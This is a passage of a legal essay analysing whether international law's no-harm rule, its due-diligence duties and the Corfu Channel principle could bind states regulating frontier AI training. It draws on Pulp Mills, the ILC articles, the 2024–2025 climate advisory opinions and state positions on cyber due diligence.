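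*Pulp Mills* referred to industrial activities, but the court later held that the principle applied generally to activities that might cause significant harm across a border. This makes it easier to argue that the duty covers a training run, which is not industrial in the ordinary sense, although the court was still discussing environmental harm.

Nicaragua lost on damage because it did not prove that the road's sediment, at most 2 per cent of the total in the river, caused significant harm. The court again treated its declaration as a sufficient remedy for the failure to assess. So a state can breach the duty to assess even if nobody proves significant harm, but a claimant who proves only the breach may receive no more than a declaration.

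### The International Law Commission's 2001 articles

The fullest written version of these duties is the International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Pemmaraju, who led the project when the commission completed it, gives its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The commission took up the topic in 1978 because its work on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts, and a lawful activity can injure another state even when everyone involved takes care.

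Article 1 limits the articles to activities that international law does not prohibit and that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". According to the commission's commentary, this excludes harm from a state's monetary or economic policy. It is disputed whether harm done by software qualifies.

Article 2 includes both a high probability of significant harm, as with a factory that regularly leaks into a river, and a low probability of disastrous harm, as with a nuclear reactor that will almost certainly never melt down. Fears about frontier AI are closer to the second kind of risk. The article gives no figure for how low the probability can be. It defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, which is broader than paragraph 101 of *Pulp Mills*.

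Under article 3, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. The commentary treats this as a duty of due diligence, which requires care in proportion to the risk. It allows a state's level of economic development to affect how much care is due, but not to excuse the state altogether.

The next articles set out a procedure for meeting that duty. The state must require prior authorisation for any risky activity, whether new or already under way, and for any major change to one. It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm. If the assessment shows a risk of significant cross-border harm, the state must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the relevant information, and wait up to six months for a reply before it decides. It must consult them if they ask. If the states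 cannot agree, it may still authorise the activity but must take the other states' interests into account.

A state that has not been notified can request the procedure if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk. The state of origin may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much information as it can. This exception could cover much of what a foreign government would want to know about a frontier model.

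When states consult, article 10 directs them to look for an equitable balance of interests. It lists six factors, which are not exhaustive:

- how great the risk of significant cross-border harm is, and whether there are ways to prevent, reduce or repair the harm
- how important the activity is, weighing its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin against the potential harm to the affected state
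- the risk of significant harm to the environment, and whether there are ways to prevent it, reduce it or restore the environment
- how far the state of origin and, where appropriate, the affected state are prepared to contribute to the cost of prevention
- whether the activity would remain economically viable after paying for prevention, and whether it could be done elsewhere, done differently or replaced
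- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities, and the standards in comparable regional or international practice

The second factor lets a government argue that the benefits of AI justify some risk to foreigners. The last one would count against a claimant with equally lax rules of its own, as in Missouri's suit against Illinois. Some participants in the General Assembly's legal committee wondered whether balancing these factors would dilute the duty of care. According to an International Law Commission record, Pemmaraju thought the balancing defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way and did not dilute it.

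The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them, and a status page for the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. An article therefore binds states only if it reflects customary law, which a claimant has to show for each article. The duties to prevent significant harm and to assess the risk of it are well established, because the ICJ has recognised both. Article 13, on informing the public and asking for its views, is less well established. Argentina relied on it in *Pulp Mills*, but the court held that it created no legal duty to consult the people affected.

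Two disagreements from the drafting would come up again over AI. The first was about states that do not understand the risks on their own territory. Developing countries had in mind the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. One proposal would have presumed that the state of origin knew of the risks unless evidence showed otherwise, but Pemmaraju recalls that it did not satisfy these countries. A country that hosts a foreign developer's data centre could make the same complaint today.

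The other disagreement was about what should happen when a state neglects its duties. The first draft provided that a failure to take a required step would not in itself give the affected state a right of action. Julio Barbosa, who took over the project in 1985, proposed deleting that sentence but would still have allowed redress only if the failure led to harm. The ICJ did not require harm when it found that Uruguay, in 2010, and Costa Rica, in 2015, had broken procedural duties, although their opponents had not proved significant damage.

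## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ told states to be vigilant but did not explain how much vigilance a given danger requires. International judges have since said more about this in advisory opinions, first on deep-sea mining and then on climate change. The climate opinions are a useful parallel for AI because they concern a global danger that comes largely from private companies. The judges also had an agreed numerical goal, limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and the ICJ had to consider what duties states outside the climate treaties have.

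### The law of the sea tribunal

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2011, its Seabed Disputes Chamber gave an opinion about companies that want to mine the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Such a company needs a state to sponsor it. The Pacific island state of Nauru had sponsored one and worried that it could not afford to pay if the company did serious damage. The chamber answered that a sponsoring state is not automatically liable for damage the company causes, and that the state's main duty is to take proper care to make the company follow the rules.

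The chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". Precautions that are good enough today may not be once scientists learn more. The standard also has to be "more severe for the riskier activities". Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than extracting them, so a state has to supervise extraction more closely.

The chamber also went further than *Pulp Mills* on precaution by making it part of due diligence. A state fails to meet its due diligence obligation if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence about the possible harm is insufficient.

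Nauru had hoped that developing countries would face lighter duties. The chamber mostly rejected this, because mining companies might otherwise set up subsidiaries in those countries to get laxer rules. An AI developer could similarly look for a country with lenient rules.

The full tribunal gave its climate opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. It held that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution, so states that have joined the Convention must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. This is an obligation of conduct, but the tribunal called the standard of care stringent because the risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea is high. The tribunal also held that the necessary measures must be determined objectively, rather than by each government for itself, based on the best available science, the relevant international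 rules and standards, and the state's means and capabilities.

The tribunal added that the standard can be even stricter for pollution that damages other states. The Swiss court in the shooting-range case, by contrast, had required no extra care near a border. If the tribunal's view applied outside the law of the sea, a state that was reckless with its own people could not defend itself by saying it treated foreigners no worse.

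But the tribunal was interpreting a treaty, and the United States has never joined it.

### The Inter-American Court

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published a climate opinion in July 2025 that started from the rights of people rather than those of neighbouring states. According to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ*, the court found that the climate emergency affects many protected rights and that states have duties to prevent harm, regulate and co-operate.

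The Inter-American Court held that states owe "enhanced due diligence", meaning that the gravity and urgency of the climate emergency make their ordinary duty to protect human rights more demanding. States must assess the risks in depth, take ambitious measures against the worst outcomes, use the best available science and keep checking whether the measures work. They must also supervise companies, inform the public and let people take part in decisions, which goes further than *Pulp Mills*. The opinion carries most weight in the Americas, and a government elsewhere could reply that it rests on a regional human rights system.

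### Why the climate standard is stringent

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for an opinion in March 2023, after a campaign started by law students and led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025).

In paragraphs 132 to 139, the court explains why the no-harm rule covers the climate. Participating states generally agreed that customary law requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment, but some denied that this included climate change. They argued that the court had applied the rule only to direct cross-border harm, whereas warming is cumulative and global. The court disagreed. It had said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must also respect the environment in areas beyond national control, so the duty could not be limited to direct cross-border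 harm.

The climate advisory opinions weaken the argument that the no-harm rule applies only to harms such as cross-border smoke and damage to shared rivers. They don't refute it, because the climate, unlike a language model, is part of the environment.

The court then considered how much care states owe, which normally depends on each state's circumstances. In paragraph 137, however, it held that the overall character of a risk can justify a general standard, and it gave several reasons for setting one here. Science has "indisputably" established the risk to the climate, and the risk is urgent. Every state contributes to it, though to very different degrees, and every state is affected. In paragraph 138 the court concluded that the standard is stringent and that states must show heightened vigilance. Later, discussing the climate plans that states submit under the Paris Agreement, it said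 that each state has to do its "utmost".

A stringent duty is still a duty of conduct. The court cited its 2007 judgment, which treated the duty to prevent genocide the same way.

A claimant seeking the same standard for frontier AI could argue that the risk is global and urgent, but not that it is indisputable, because experts disagree about it.

### The sliding scale and cumulative harm

In paragraph 274 the court confirmed that the duty to prevent begins when there is a risk of significant harm. The duty continues after some harm has occurred if more may follow.

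Under paragraph 275, whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The standard of conduct follows a sliding scale: the more probable and serious the possible harm, "the more demanding the required standard of conduct". States have to consider both the immediate and the long-term risks of what they are doing now.

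Suppose a state has two dams upstream of a border, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The first would kill 1,000 people in a foreign village and the second would kill a million in a foreign city. The state has to take more care with the second dam. If engineers then reduce the second dam's annual chance of failure to one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths is ten a year for each dam. The court did not say whether the state would then owe the same care for both, or whether the possible loss of a whole city would still require more. It said that the risk and the level of harm should be assessed "combined", among other factors, but gave no formula for combining them.

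A government can therefore use the sliding scale to work out that a more dangerous activity needs stronger precautions, but not how strong they have to be or when the remaining risk is low enough.

The court held in paragraphs 276 to 279 that the duty applies to cumulative harm, although no single power station changes the climate noticeably and a small country's emissions make almost no difference. A risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if each state's share is hard to work out. States have to assess how their activities add to those of others and avert the combined risk through a co-ordinated response.

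Brunnée concludes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that this defeats the "drop in the ocean" defence. A limit on each AI model still allows many small risks to add up to a large one, and the same reasoning would help with that problem.

### Breach without harm

Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, also thinks the opinion establishes that a state can break the no-harm rule before anyone is hurt. In her view, *Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rica and Nicaragua cases had seemed to suggest that a state which skipped a procedural step did not violate the rule itself unless harm followed. In the climate opinion, the court said that failing to take appropriate action may be a wrongful act "whether that act causes harm or not". A state still has to prove harm to get compensation, but not if it only wants the conduct to stop.

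Brunnée argues that a state that never assesses the risk could therefore be in breach of the duty to prevent, because it can hardly prevent a danger it has not examined. Her argument is persuasive and closes much of the gap for dangers that have not yet materialised. But the court was discussing a danger that it found was already causing significant harm. A government defending its AI policy would say that no court has yet found a breach of the duty to prevent where the harm was wholly in the future and experts disagreed about whether it would occur.

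The court also held that states owe their climate duties to all other states (obligations *erga omnes*). Any state can therefore demand that another comply, even if it has suffered no special injury. Brunnée infers that states owe all duties of harm prevention to everyone, which goes further than the court did. The inference makes sense for a danger to the whole world, but less for smoke that drifts into one valley. A state with a right to complain still needs a court with jurisdiction over the other state.

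### The elements of due diligence

In paragraphs 281 to 299 the court went through what a careful state does.

As in *Pulp Mills*, a state must take appropriate measures, which include regulating public and private operators and enforcing its rules vigilantly. For the climate, these measures must include rules designed to achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. Measures that help people adapt to a warmer climate also count, since they reduce the risk of harm. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

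**Scientific and technological information.** A state must actively seek the information it needs to judge how probable and how serious the harm is, and staying ignorant is no defence. The standard rises when there is generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable, and new knowledge can raise it further. The court expects states to use readily available technology that would deal with the risk, taking account of its cost and using caution if it brings risks of its own. A state that lacks the capacity to obtain or act on the science may not be at fault for failing to prevent the harm.

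The court had an unusually good source in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which it treated as the best available science. The judges therefore did not have to choose between competing experts, as they had to in *Pulp Mills*.

The court held in paragraph 287 that the standards that determine due diligence can come from "binding and non-binding norms". They can include recommended technical practices and some decisions that states take at the yearly climate conferences. These decisions can also be evidence of customary law if they reflect what states do and what they believe the law requires.

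This may be the most important of the elements for a new technology. A court can use a voluntary standard to judge whether a state was careful, even though the standard does not become a treaty. A state could therefore be judged against guidance it never promised to follow. That partly revives the consent objection, but the state's legal duty would still be the general duty to take care, and it could argue that its own methods worked just as well.

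The court confirmed that richer states have to do more. The climate treaties call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and it also takes account of each state's past emissions. The court placed states along a spectrum, so a country's duties increase as it develops. Foster reports that Judge Xue thought this description distorted the structure of the climate treaties.

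The court added that limited means do not justify undue delay. Its approach is still more lenient than that of the Seabed Chamber, which refused to give developing countries lighter duties. The difference is understandable because a state can choose whether to sponsor a mining company, while every state has some emissions. Differentiation by capability is also a direct reply to the difference objection, since one duty can require different things of different states.

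In paragraphs 293 and 294, the court adopted the Seabed Chamber's view that a state breaks its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. It also cited Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states the precautionary approach but refers only to cost-effective measures.

The court made the climate standard stringent partly because the science is so clear, which is in some tension with the principle that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The two are consistent if a plausible risk is enough to require some precautions and better evidence requires more. But the court did not say how much a state must do about a catastrophic harm whose probability nobody can estimate, which is the hard case for frontier AI.

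**Risk assessment.** The court treated the environmental assessment from *Pulp Mills* as one example of a general rule that states must assess risks to the environment. Each state still decides what its assessments contain, subject to due diligence. Because emissions come from so many sources, a state may reasonably use a general procedure that covers many kinds of activity. It should also assess particularly significant projects individually, including their possible downstream effects. For an oil field, that could mean counting the emissions from burning the oil as well as from drilling for it. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland argued that states must consider these downstream effects when they license or subsidise fossil fuels.

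The duty to notify and consult other states is more limited. As in the case about Costa Rica's road, it applies only where consultation is needed to prevent significant harm. For the climate, the court thought notification was particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts, for example when a state changes its policy on exploiting fossil fuels, or when other states need information to co-operate.

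### Objective determination

The court admitted in paragraph 300 that applying these elements "may be a complex operation". It still held that whether a risk of significant harm exists, and what due diligence requires in response, "should be determined objectively".

A government therefore does not comply merely because it sincerely believes it has done enough. Another state can challenge its judgement, and a court with jurisdiction can decide against it. The test is objective, but two competent judges could still apply all its elements to the same state and disagree, because the court that set out those elements did not rank or weight them.

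### The duty to co-operate

The court recognised a second customary duty, to co-operate for the protection of the environment, reasoning that states acting separately may achieve little against a shared danger. Under paragraph 304, states "are not required to conclude treaties", but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. Co-operation must also be sustained, so a state can't discharge the duty by attending one summit.

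The next few paragraphs are more demanding of states. In paragraph 305 the court said that states must co-operate to achieve concrete targets for cutting emissions, or a method for determining what each state should contribute. In paragraph 306 it said that states have some discretion in regulating emissions, but rejected the idea that their efforts are purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. In paragraph 307 it said that the customary duties are a standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states need to negotiate new ones.

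These statements are consistent if the duty is to try to reach agreement. A state may reject a particular treaty because it finds the terms unfair, but it would have much more difficulty defending a refusal to discuss any common target. If a similar duty existed for AI, governments would have to negotiate seriously about tolerable risk but would not have to accept any particular number. However, the customary duty that the court recognised concerns the environment, so a claimant would first have to show that it extends to AI.

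### Where 1.5°C came from and whom it binds

The 1.5°C goal began as a demand from small island states, which expected to suffer most from warming. Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, most governments that discussed a temperature limit had 2°C in mind, which the island states argued would be disastrous for them. At Cancún in 2010, governments adopted a 2°C goal and agreed to review whether it should be lower. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the parties aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A special IPCC report in 2018 set out how much worse the effects would be at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

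Scientists could estimate the damage at each temperature, but governments had to decide how much damage was acceptable, and that took them years.

The text of the Paris Agreement makes 1.5°C a softer aim, but the ICJ held in paragraph 224 that 1.5°C has become the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". The court relied on later conference decisions, in which the parties resolved in 2021 to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and in 2023 encouraged one another to set targets in line with it. Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, a later agreement between the parties can show what their treaty means, so the change did not require a new treaty.

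The number still does not tell any particular country how much to emit. The court described the temperature goal as addressed to the parties as a whole. It affects individual states through their nationally determined contributions, the climate plans that they submit every five years. Each state has to do the following:

1. It must prepare, submit and maintain a plan. This is an obligation of result, so a state that submits nothing is in breach.
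2. It must make each plan more demanding than the last and reflect its "highest possible ambition". The court rejected the argument that states can put whatever they like in their plans. All the plans taken together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C.
3. It must take measures at home that aim to achieve the plan. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts and narrowly misses its own target is not in breach of this duty.

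Under the second duty, if countries' plans together would lead to more than 1.5°C of warming, at least one country has promised too little. It is unclear which, because the treaty does not divide the necessary cuts between countries. In 2023 the parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting global emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019, but they did not divide these cuts between countries either.

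The older Kyoto Protocol set individual emissions targets for 37 developed and formerly communist countries and for the European Union. Together, they had to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A court could simply compare a country's emissions with its target. No commitment period has followed the one that ended in 2020.

Some lawyers worry that the court's reading will make it harder for states to reach agreement. Brunnée cites Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, who asked in 2025 whether the opinion had damaged the techniques that negotiators use to solve diplomatic problems. One such technique is vague wording. The Paris Agreement says that a state's plan "will" represent a progression, instead of "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, but the court still treated "will" as prescriptive. A government that fears a similar reading might refuse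 soft language about AI risk that it would once have accepted.

The court held that states outside the treaties owe the same customary duties as other states, and that what treaty parties do to carry out their commitments helps to show what those duties require. It did not hold that custom obliges states outside the treaties to meet the 1.5°C goal. Such a state may satisfy custom if it co-operates with the parties in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies are good enough (paragraph 315).

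Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden of proof, which Argentina had to carry in *Pulp Mills*. A state that had left the Paris Agreement, such as the United States, might now have to explain why its policies amount to due diligence. The number would not bind that state directly, but the state would have to answer a case based on what other states had agreed.

Joining the treaties does not guarantee compliance with customary international law either. The court said that, at present, a state's full compliance with the climate treaties, as the court interprets them, suggests that the state "substantially complies" with its customary duties, but it added that those duties remain independent of the treaties. Four judges stressed in a joint declaration that complying with the treaties does not automatically establish compliance with custom.

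### Whether a court can set a percentage

In a declaration attached to the opinion, Judge Georg Nolte argued that a court could not derive "fixed quantitative mitigation obligations" from a state's general customary duty alone. According to Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, his reason was that this would require judges to "engage in climate policy". Nolte thought the treaties should guide courts in deciding what the customary duty contains.

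A declaration expresses only the view of the judge who writes it, but Nolte's is consistent with the opinion, in which the court set no percentage for any state. Setting one would be difficult. To work out the Netherlands' share of global cuts, for example, a judge would have to decide how much weight to give past emissions, population, wealth and the cost of making the cuts, and couldn't do so on scientific evidence alone.

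Mayer looks for a way to judge compliance without a percentage. He argues that the ICJ hints at a method based on indicators, which he calls "indicia". A court would begin with the steps expected of a careful state. In climate policy these include a long-term strategy, medium-term targets, policies that could plausibly meet the targets, assessments of major projects and regular reports on emissions. If a state repeatedly failed to take such steps, the court would presume that it was not exercising due diligence. The state could then try to rebut the presumption.

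Much of the test concerns whether the state's conduct is consistent. If a government promises to cut emissions by 40 per cent but adopts policies that would cut them by 10 per cent, the court can treat that gap as evidence against it without deciding whether 40 per cent was the right promise. The court can also consider non-binding standards, such as the parties' call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

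Mayer finds a similar approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case that a group of older Swiss women won at the European Court of Human Rights in April 2024. The court found serious gaps in Swiss climate policy, including the failure to quantify national emissions limits through a carbon budget or otherwise, but it did not tell Switzerland how much it could emit.

Under this method, a state with a very low target can still be consistent, so courts would need outside standards to identify an inadequate promise. A government could also produce all the right documents while emissions kept rising. Mayer acknowledges that it is unclear which indicators courts should use and how to weight them. He had defended the same method in a 2022 book. The ICJ never explicitly adopted the method, but it is a plausible reading of paragraph 300, where the court said that the elements of due diligence can guide a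 decision "individually and in combination".

The best-known counterexample is *Urgenda*, which the Dutch Supreme Court decided in December 2019. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the government for doing too little about climate change. The court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had earlier aimed for 30 per cent but was later planning for 20.

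The figure came from the IPCC, which in 2007 had described emissions cuts of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 for developed countries as a group, in a scenario intended to keep warming to about 2°C. Governments had repeatedly referred to that range at climate conferences, and the Netherlands had accepted that cuts of this size were necessary. The Supreme Court chose the bottom of the range and left the government to decide how to reach it.

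*Urgenda* does not strictly contradict Nolte, who objected to a figure derived from custom alone. The Dutch court based the order on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty the Netherlands had joined, and used customary law to help interpret them. But the case challenges his concern about the proper role of judges, and it shows that Mayer's indicators are not the only workable method. The judges set a minimum percentage, and the government could understand exactly what it had to do.

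Few courts have followed them. According to Mayer, most have worried that setting a target would exceed their judicial role, or that they lacked the ability to weigh climate policy against other priorities. In 2023, however, a Brussels appeal court ordered Belgian authorities to cut emissions by 55 per cent by 2030.

A later Dutch case shows how much a court needs an accepted range. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court set the order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which an individual company should cut them. A court asked to limit the probability of an AI catastrophe would have even less guidance, because governments have not endorsed any range of tolerable probabilities from which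 it could take the minimum.

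## Corfu Channel and the dispute over cyberspace

The decisions on smoke, rivers and climate concern the environment, but people who worry about frontier AI mostly fear other harms, such as an engineered pandemic, a disabled power grid or a financial crash. A government that wants protection from these harms can rely on a more general duty that the ICJ stated in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, or it can argue that the no-harm rule was never limited to the environment. Governments and lawyers have debated both arguments for more than a decade because of hacking.

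### The mined warships

The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland, and part of it lies in Albanian waters. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired on two British cruisers there. Albania said foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain claimed a right of innocent passage, which lets ships pass peacefully through another state's coastal waters. On 22 October it sent four warships through. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine, and the Volage struck another while towing her. Forty-four people died, according to Kenny (2023) in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*.

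Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 mines. Britain took the dispute to the UN Security Council and then to the ICJ. The court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), records that the judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. They also held unanimously that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, although Britain said its purpose was to secure evidence. By the same reasoning, a country that suspected a danger inside a foreign data centre could not lawfully break in to look for proof.

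Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, or that Yugoslav ships had done so with Albania's collusion, but the court found neither claim established. The case therefore depended on whether Albania had known about the minefield. The court refused to infer this merely from Albania's control of its own waters. But it recognised that a victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory, so it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

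The judges looked first at Albania's behaviour. It had kept a close watch on the channel and demanded that ships ask permission to enter. After the explosions it protested about the British sweep, but it did not investigate who had mined its waters. Naval experts sent by the court to the Albanian coast reported that lookouts keeping a normal watch would have seen the minelayers, which must have passed about 500 metres from the shore. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Judge Krylov, the Soviet member, dissented because he thought a court should not condemn a state on probabilities.

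Albania's lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. The extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) shows that the court based the duty to warn on "certain general and well-recognized principles", because the treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime. One of these principles is that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. The court said almost nothing more about this principle, and lawyers have argued about its scope since.

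### Knowledge and rights

The *Corfu Channel* duty applies only if a state knows about an act on its territory and the act is contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule instead applies if an activity creates a risk of significant harm.

Two examples show the difference between the no-harm rule and the *Corfu Channel* duty. Suppose a chemical plant near a border operates legally but has a small chance of exploding and poisoning a foreign town. The no-harm rule applies from the start, so the state of origin has to assess the danger and regulate the plant. The *Corfu Channel* duty probably does not apply yet, because nobody has acted contrary to the other state's rights. Now suppose a gang in the same country locks the files of a foreign ministry and demands a ransom. If the police know about it, the *Corfu Channel* duty may require them to act, but it is doubtful whether the no-harm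 rule applies, because nothing physical has happened.

A training run is more like the chemical plant. A government may know that a company is training a powerful model without knowing of any act against a foreign state, because such an act may never happen.

Applying the second condition to private people takes extra reasoning because international law mostly binds states, so a criminal gang cannot, strictly speaking, violate another state's rights. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, extends the condition to private cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. Without such an extension, the duty would not cover most hackers or most misuse of AI.

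### The voluntary norm and the Tallinn Manual

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts committed through information and communications technologies. The wording closely follows *Corfu Channel*, but the experts wrote "should" and listed the sentence among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. A second group explained the norm in 2021. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or another party has notified it in good faith. It should then take feasible steps to investigate and stop the act, but does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

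The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of legal experts published in 2017 at the initiative of the same NATO centre, treats the duty as binding. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and "produce serious adverse consequences" for them. This adds a threshold of harm to the two conditions in *Corfu Channel*.

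The Tallinn Manual 2.0 rejects a general duty on states to prevent harmful cyber operations. It holds that a state that learns of an attack from a server on its territory must do what it feasibly can to stop the attack, but that international law does not require the state to make hosting companies improve their security beforehand. This would be a serious limitation for AI, since a government may be unable to stop a dangerous model once copies of it are on computers around the world.

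### What governments say

The CCDCOE entry collects governments' official statements. The table shows how widely some of them differ on whether a binding duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace.

| State or group | Year | Binding duty? | In its own words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 2019 | Yes | "a customary obligation" |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Yes | "an obligation in its own right" |
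| Germany | 2021 | Yes | "applicable to the cyber context as well" |
| Norway | 2021 | Yes | applies "regardless of the nature of the activity" |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes | "applies online as it does offline" |
| African Union | 2024 | Yes | "every State is under an obligation" |
| Austria | 2024 | Yes | "also applicable to cyber activities" |
| Israel | 2020 | No | does not "translate into a binding rule" |
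| New Zealand | 2020 | Doubtful | "not yet convinced" |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Not established | "not yet State practice sufficient" |
| United States | 2021 | Not established | "has not identified the state practice" |
| Singapore | 2021 | Undecided | asks about practical applications, "if any" |
| Canada | 2022 | Undecided | "continues to study this matter" |

New Zealand's entry may be out of date, because *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025) lists due diligence among the subjects revised in June 2025.

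Most of the individual states that accept a binding duty are European, but the African Union's statement changed the numbers considerably because the union has 55 members. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, counts more than 100 states that have published a position on international law in cyberspace, alone or jointly, including states that doubt there is a binding duty. According to Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland and Canada still complained towards the end of a five-year UN working group on the subject that the draft report did not adequately reflect the discussion of due diligence.

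The statements from the United States and China matter most for frontier AI, and both could help a foreign claimant. The United States denied that a general duty of due diligence had been shown, but said in the next sentence that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address" it. China said in 2021 that "no State shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. Some lawyers read the Chinese statement as describing a voluntary norm, although "shall" usually indicates an obligation. Neither government has accepted a duty to look for dangers that nobody has reported.

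Governments also disagree about what a state must know to breach the duty. The African Union considers it enough that a state should have known of the wrongful act, given its technical capacity. Norway says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing an attack that uses publicly known, easily detected malware than for missing a sophisticated new one. New Zealand said in 2020 that if there were a binding duty, only actual knowledge should count. That standard would give governments a reason not to ask what their AI companies were doing.

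Austria gives the example of hackers in state A who encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry and demand a ransom. State B traces the attack to A's territory and tells A, but cannot show that A is behind it. State A rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria says that A has violated its duty, whoever the hackers were working for.

Ireland came closer to requiring prevention in 2023, when it said that a state aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to conduct harmful cyber activities must take reasonable measures to prevent them. It admitted that states have no shared understanding of how far this preventive element goes. Norway, by contrast, said that there was no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

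### The argument over a general duty

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, tried to avoid the question of whether cyberspace has its own special rule by arguing that a "patchwork" of existing duties already applies there. It includes the *Corfu Channel* duty, the no-harm rule, and duties from human rights law and the law of armed conflict. On this view, a claimant does not need evidence that states have accepted a separate custom about malware, just as a driver charged with manslaughter cannot object that the law of manslaughter does not mention electric cars. The question is whether the existing rules are broad enough to cover the new case.

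*A general obligation of due diligence in international law*, a May 2024 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, replied that they are not. Kenny had made much the same case in more detail the year before.

It says that *Corfu Channel* was about innocent passage, and that the famous sentence takes up a few lines in a long judgment. The court was explaining why Albania should have warned ships about mines it knew about. The court did not say that states had to prevent every harmful use of their territory, and reading a duty of prevention into the sentence goes beyond what it said.

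The reply also relies on the ICJ's 2007 genocide judgment, in which the court said that the duty to prevent varies from one legal instrument to another and that it was not setting out general law for all such duties. And if there were a general duty, governments would not need to negotiate separate duties of care for particular activities, and lawyers for injured states would invoke the general one before the court.

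Finally, the author warns that a duty to prevent any activity on a state's territory from harming other states' rights might cover a banking collapse, the spread of a disease, foreign broadcasts and refugees leaving a country in crisis. The author asks whether the United States would have to prevent people from using ChatGPT for harassment or political disinformation abroad. A state that failed in its duty could face countermeasures, normally illegal acts that an injured state may use to make another state comply. The author worries that states would use them more readily and that conflicts would escalate.

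The argument about wording is good, and *Corfu Channel* alone is weak support for a general duty to regulate risky technology. But the post gives too little weight to paragraph 101 of *Pulp Mills*, where the court later quoted the *Corfu Channel* principle to explain the origin of the environmental duty of prevention. That suggests the environmental rule is one application of a broader principle. The Trail Smelter principle also covers people and property.

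The objection about consequences is stronger against some versions of the duty than others. Many of the post's examples would fail the second condition of *Corfu Channel*. Unfriendly but lawful acts, for instance, are not normally contrary to another state's rights. The objection is stronger against the no-harm rule because the rule also covers lawful activities. If it applied to every kind of harm, a central bank that raised interest rates might owe a duty of care to every country whose currency fell as a result.

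The example of disease supports both sides. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations legally require states to report certain outbreaks, so the norms in this area are not all voluntary. But states wrote those duties into a special instrument, which, on the post's reasoning, is what they would do if no general duty required them to report.

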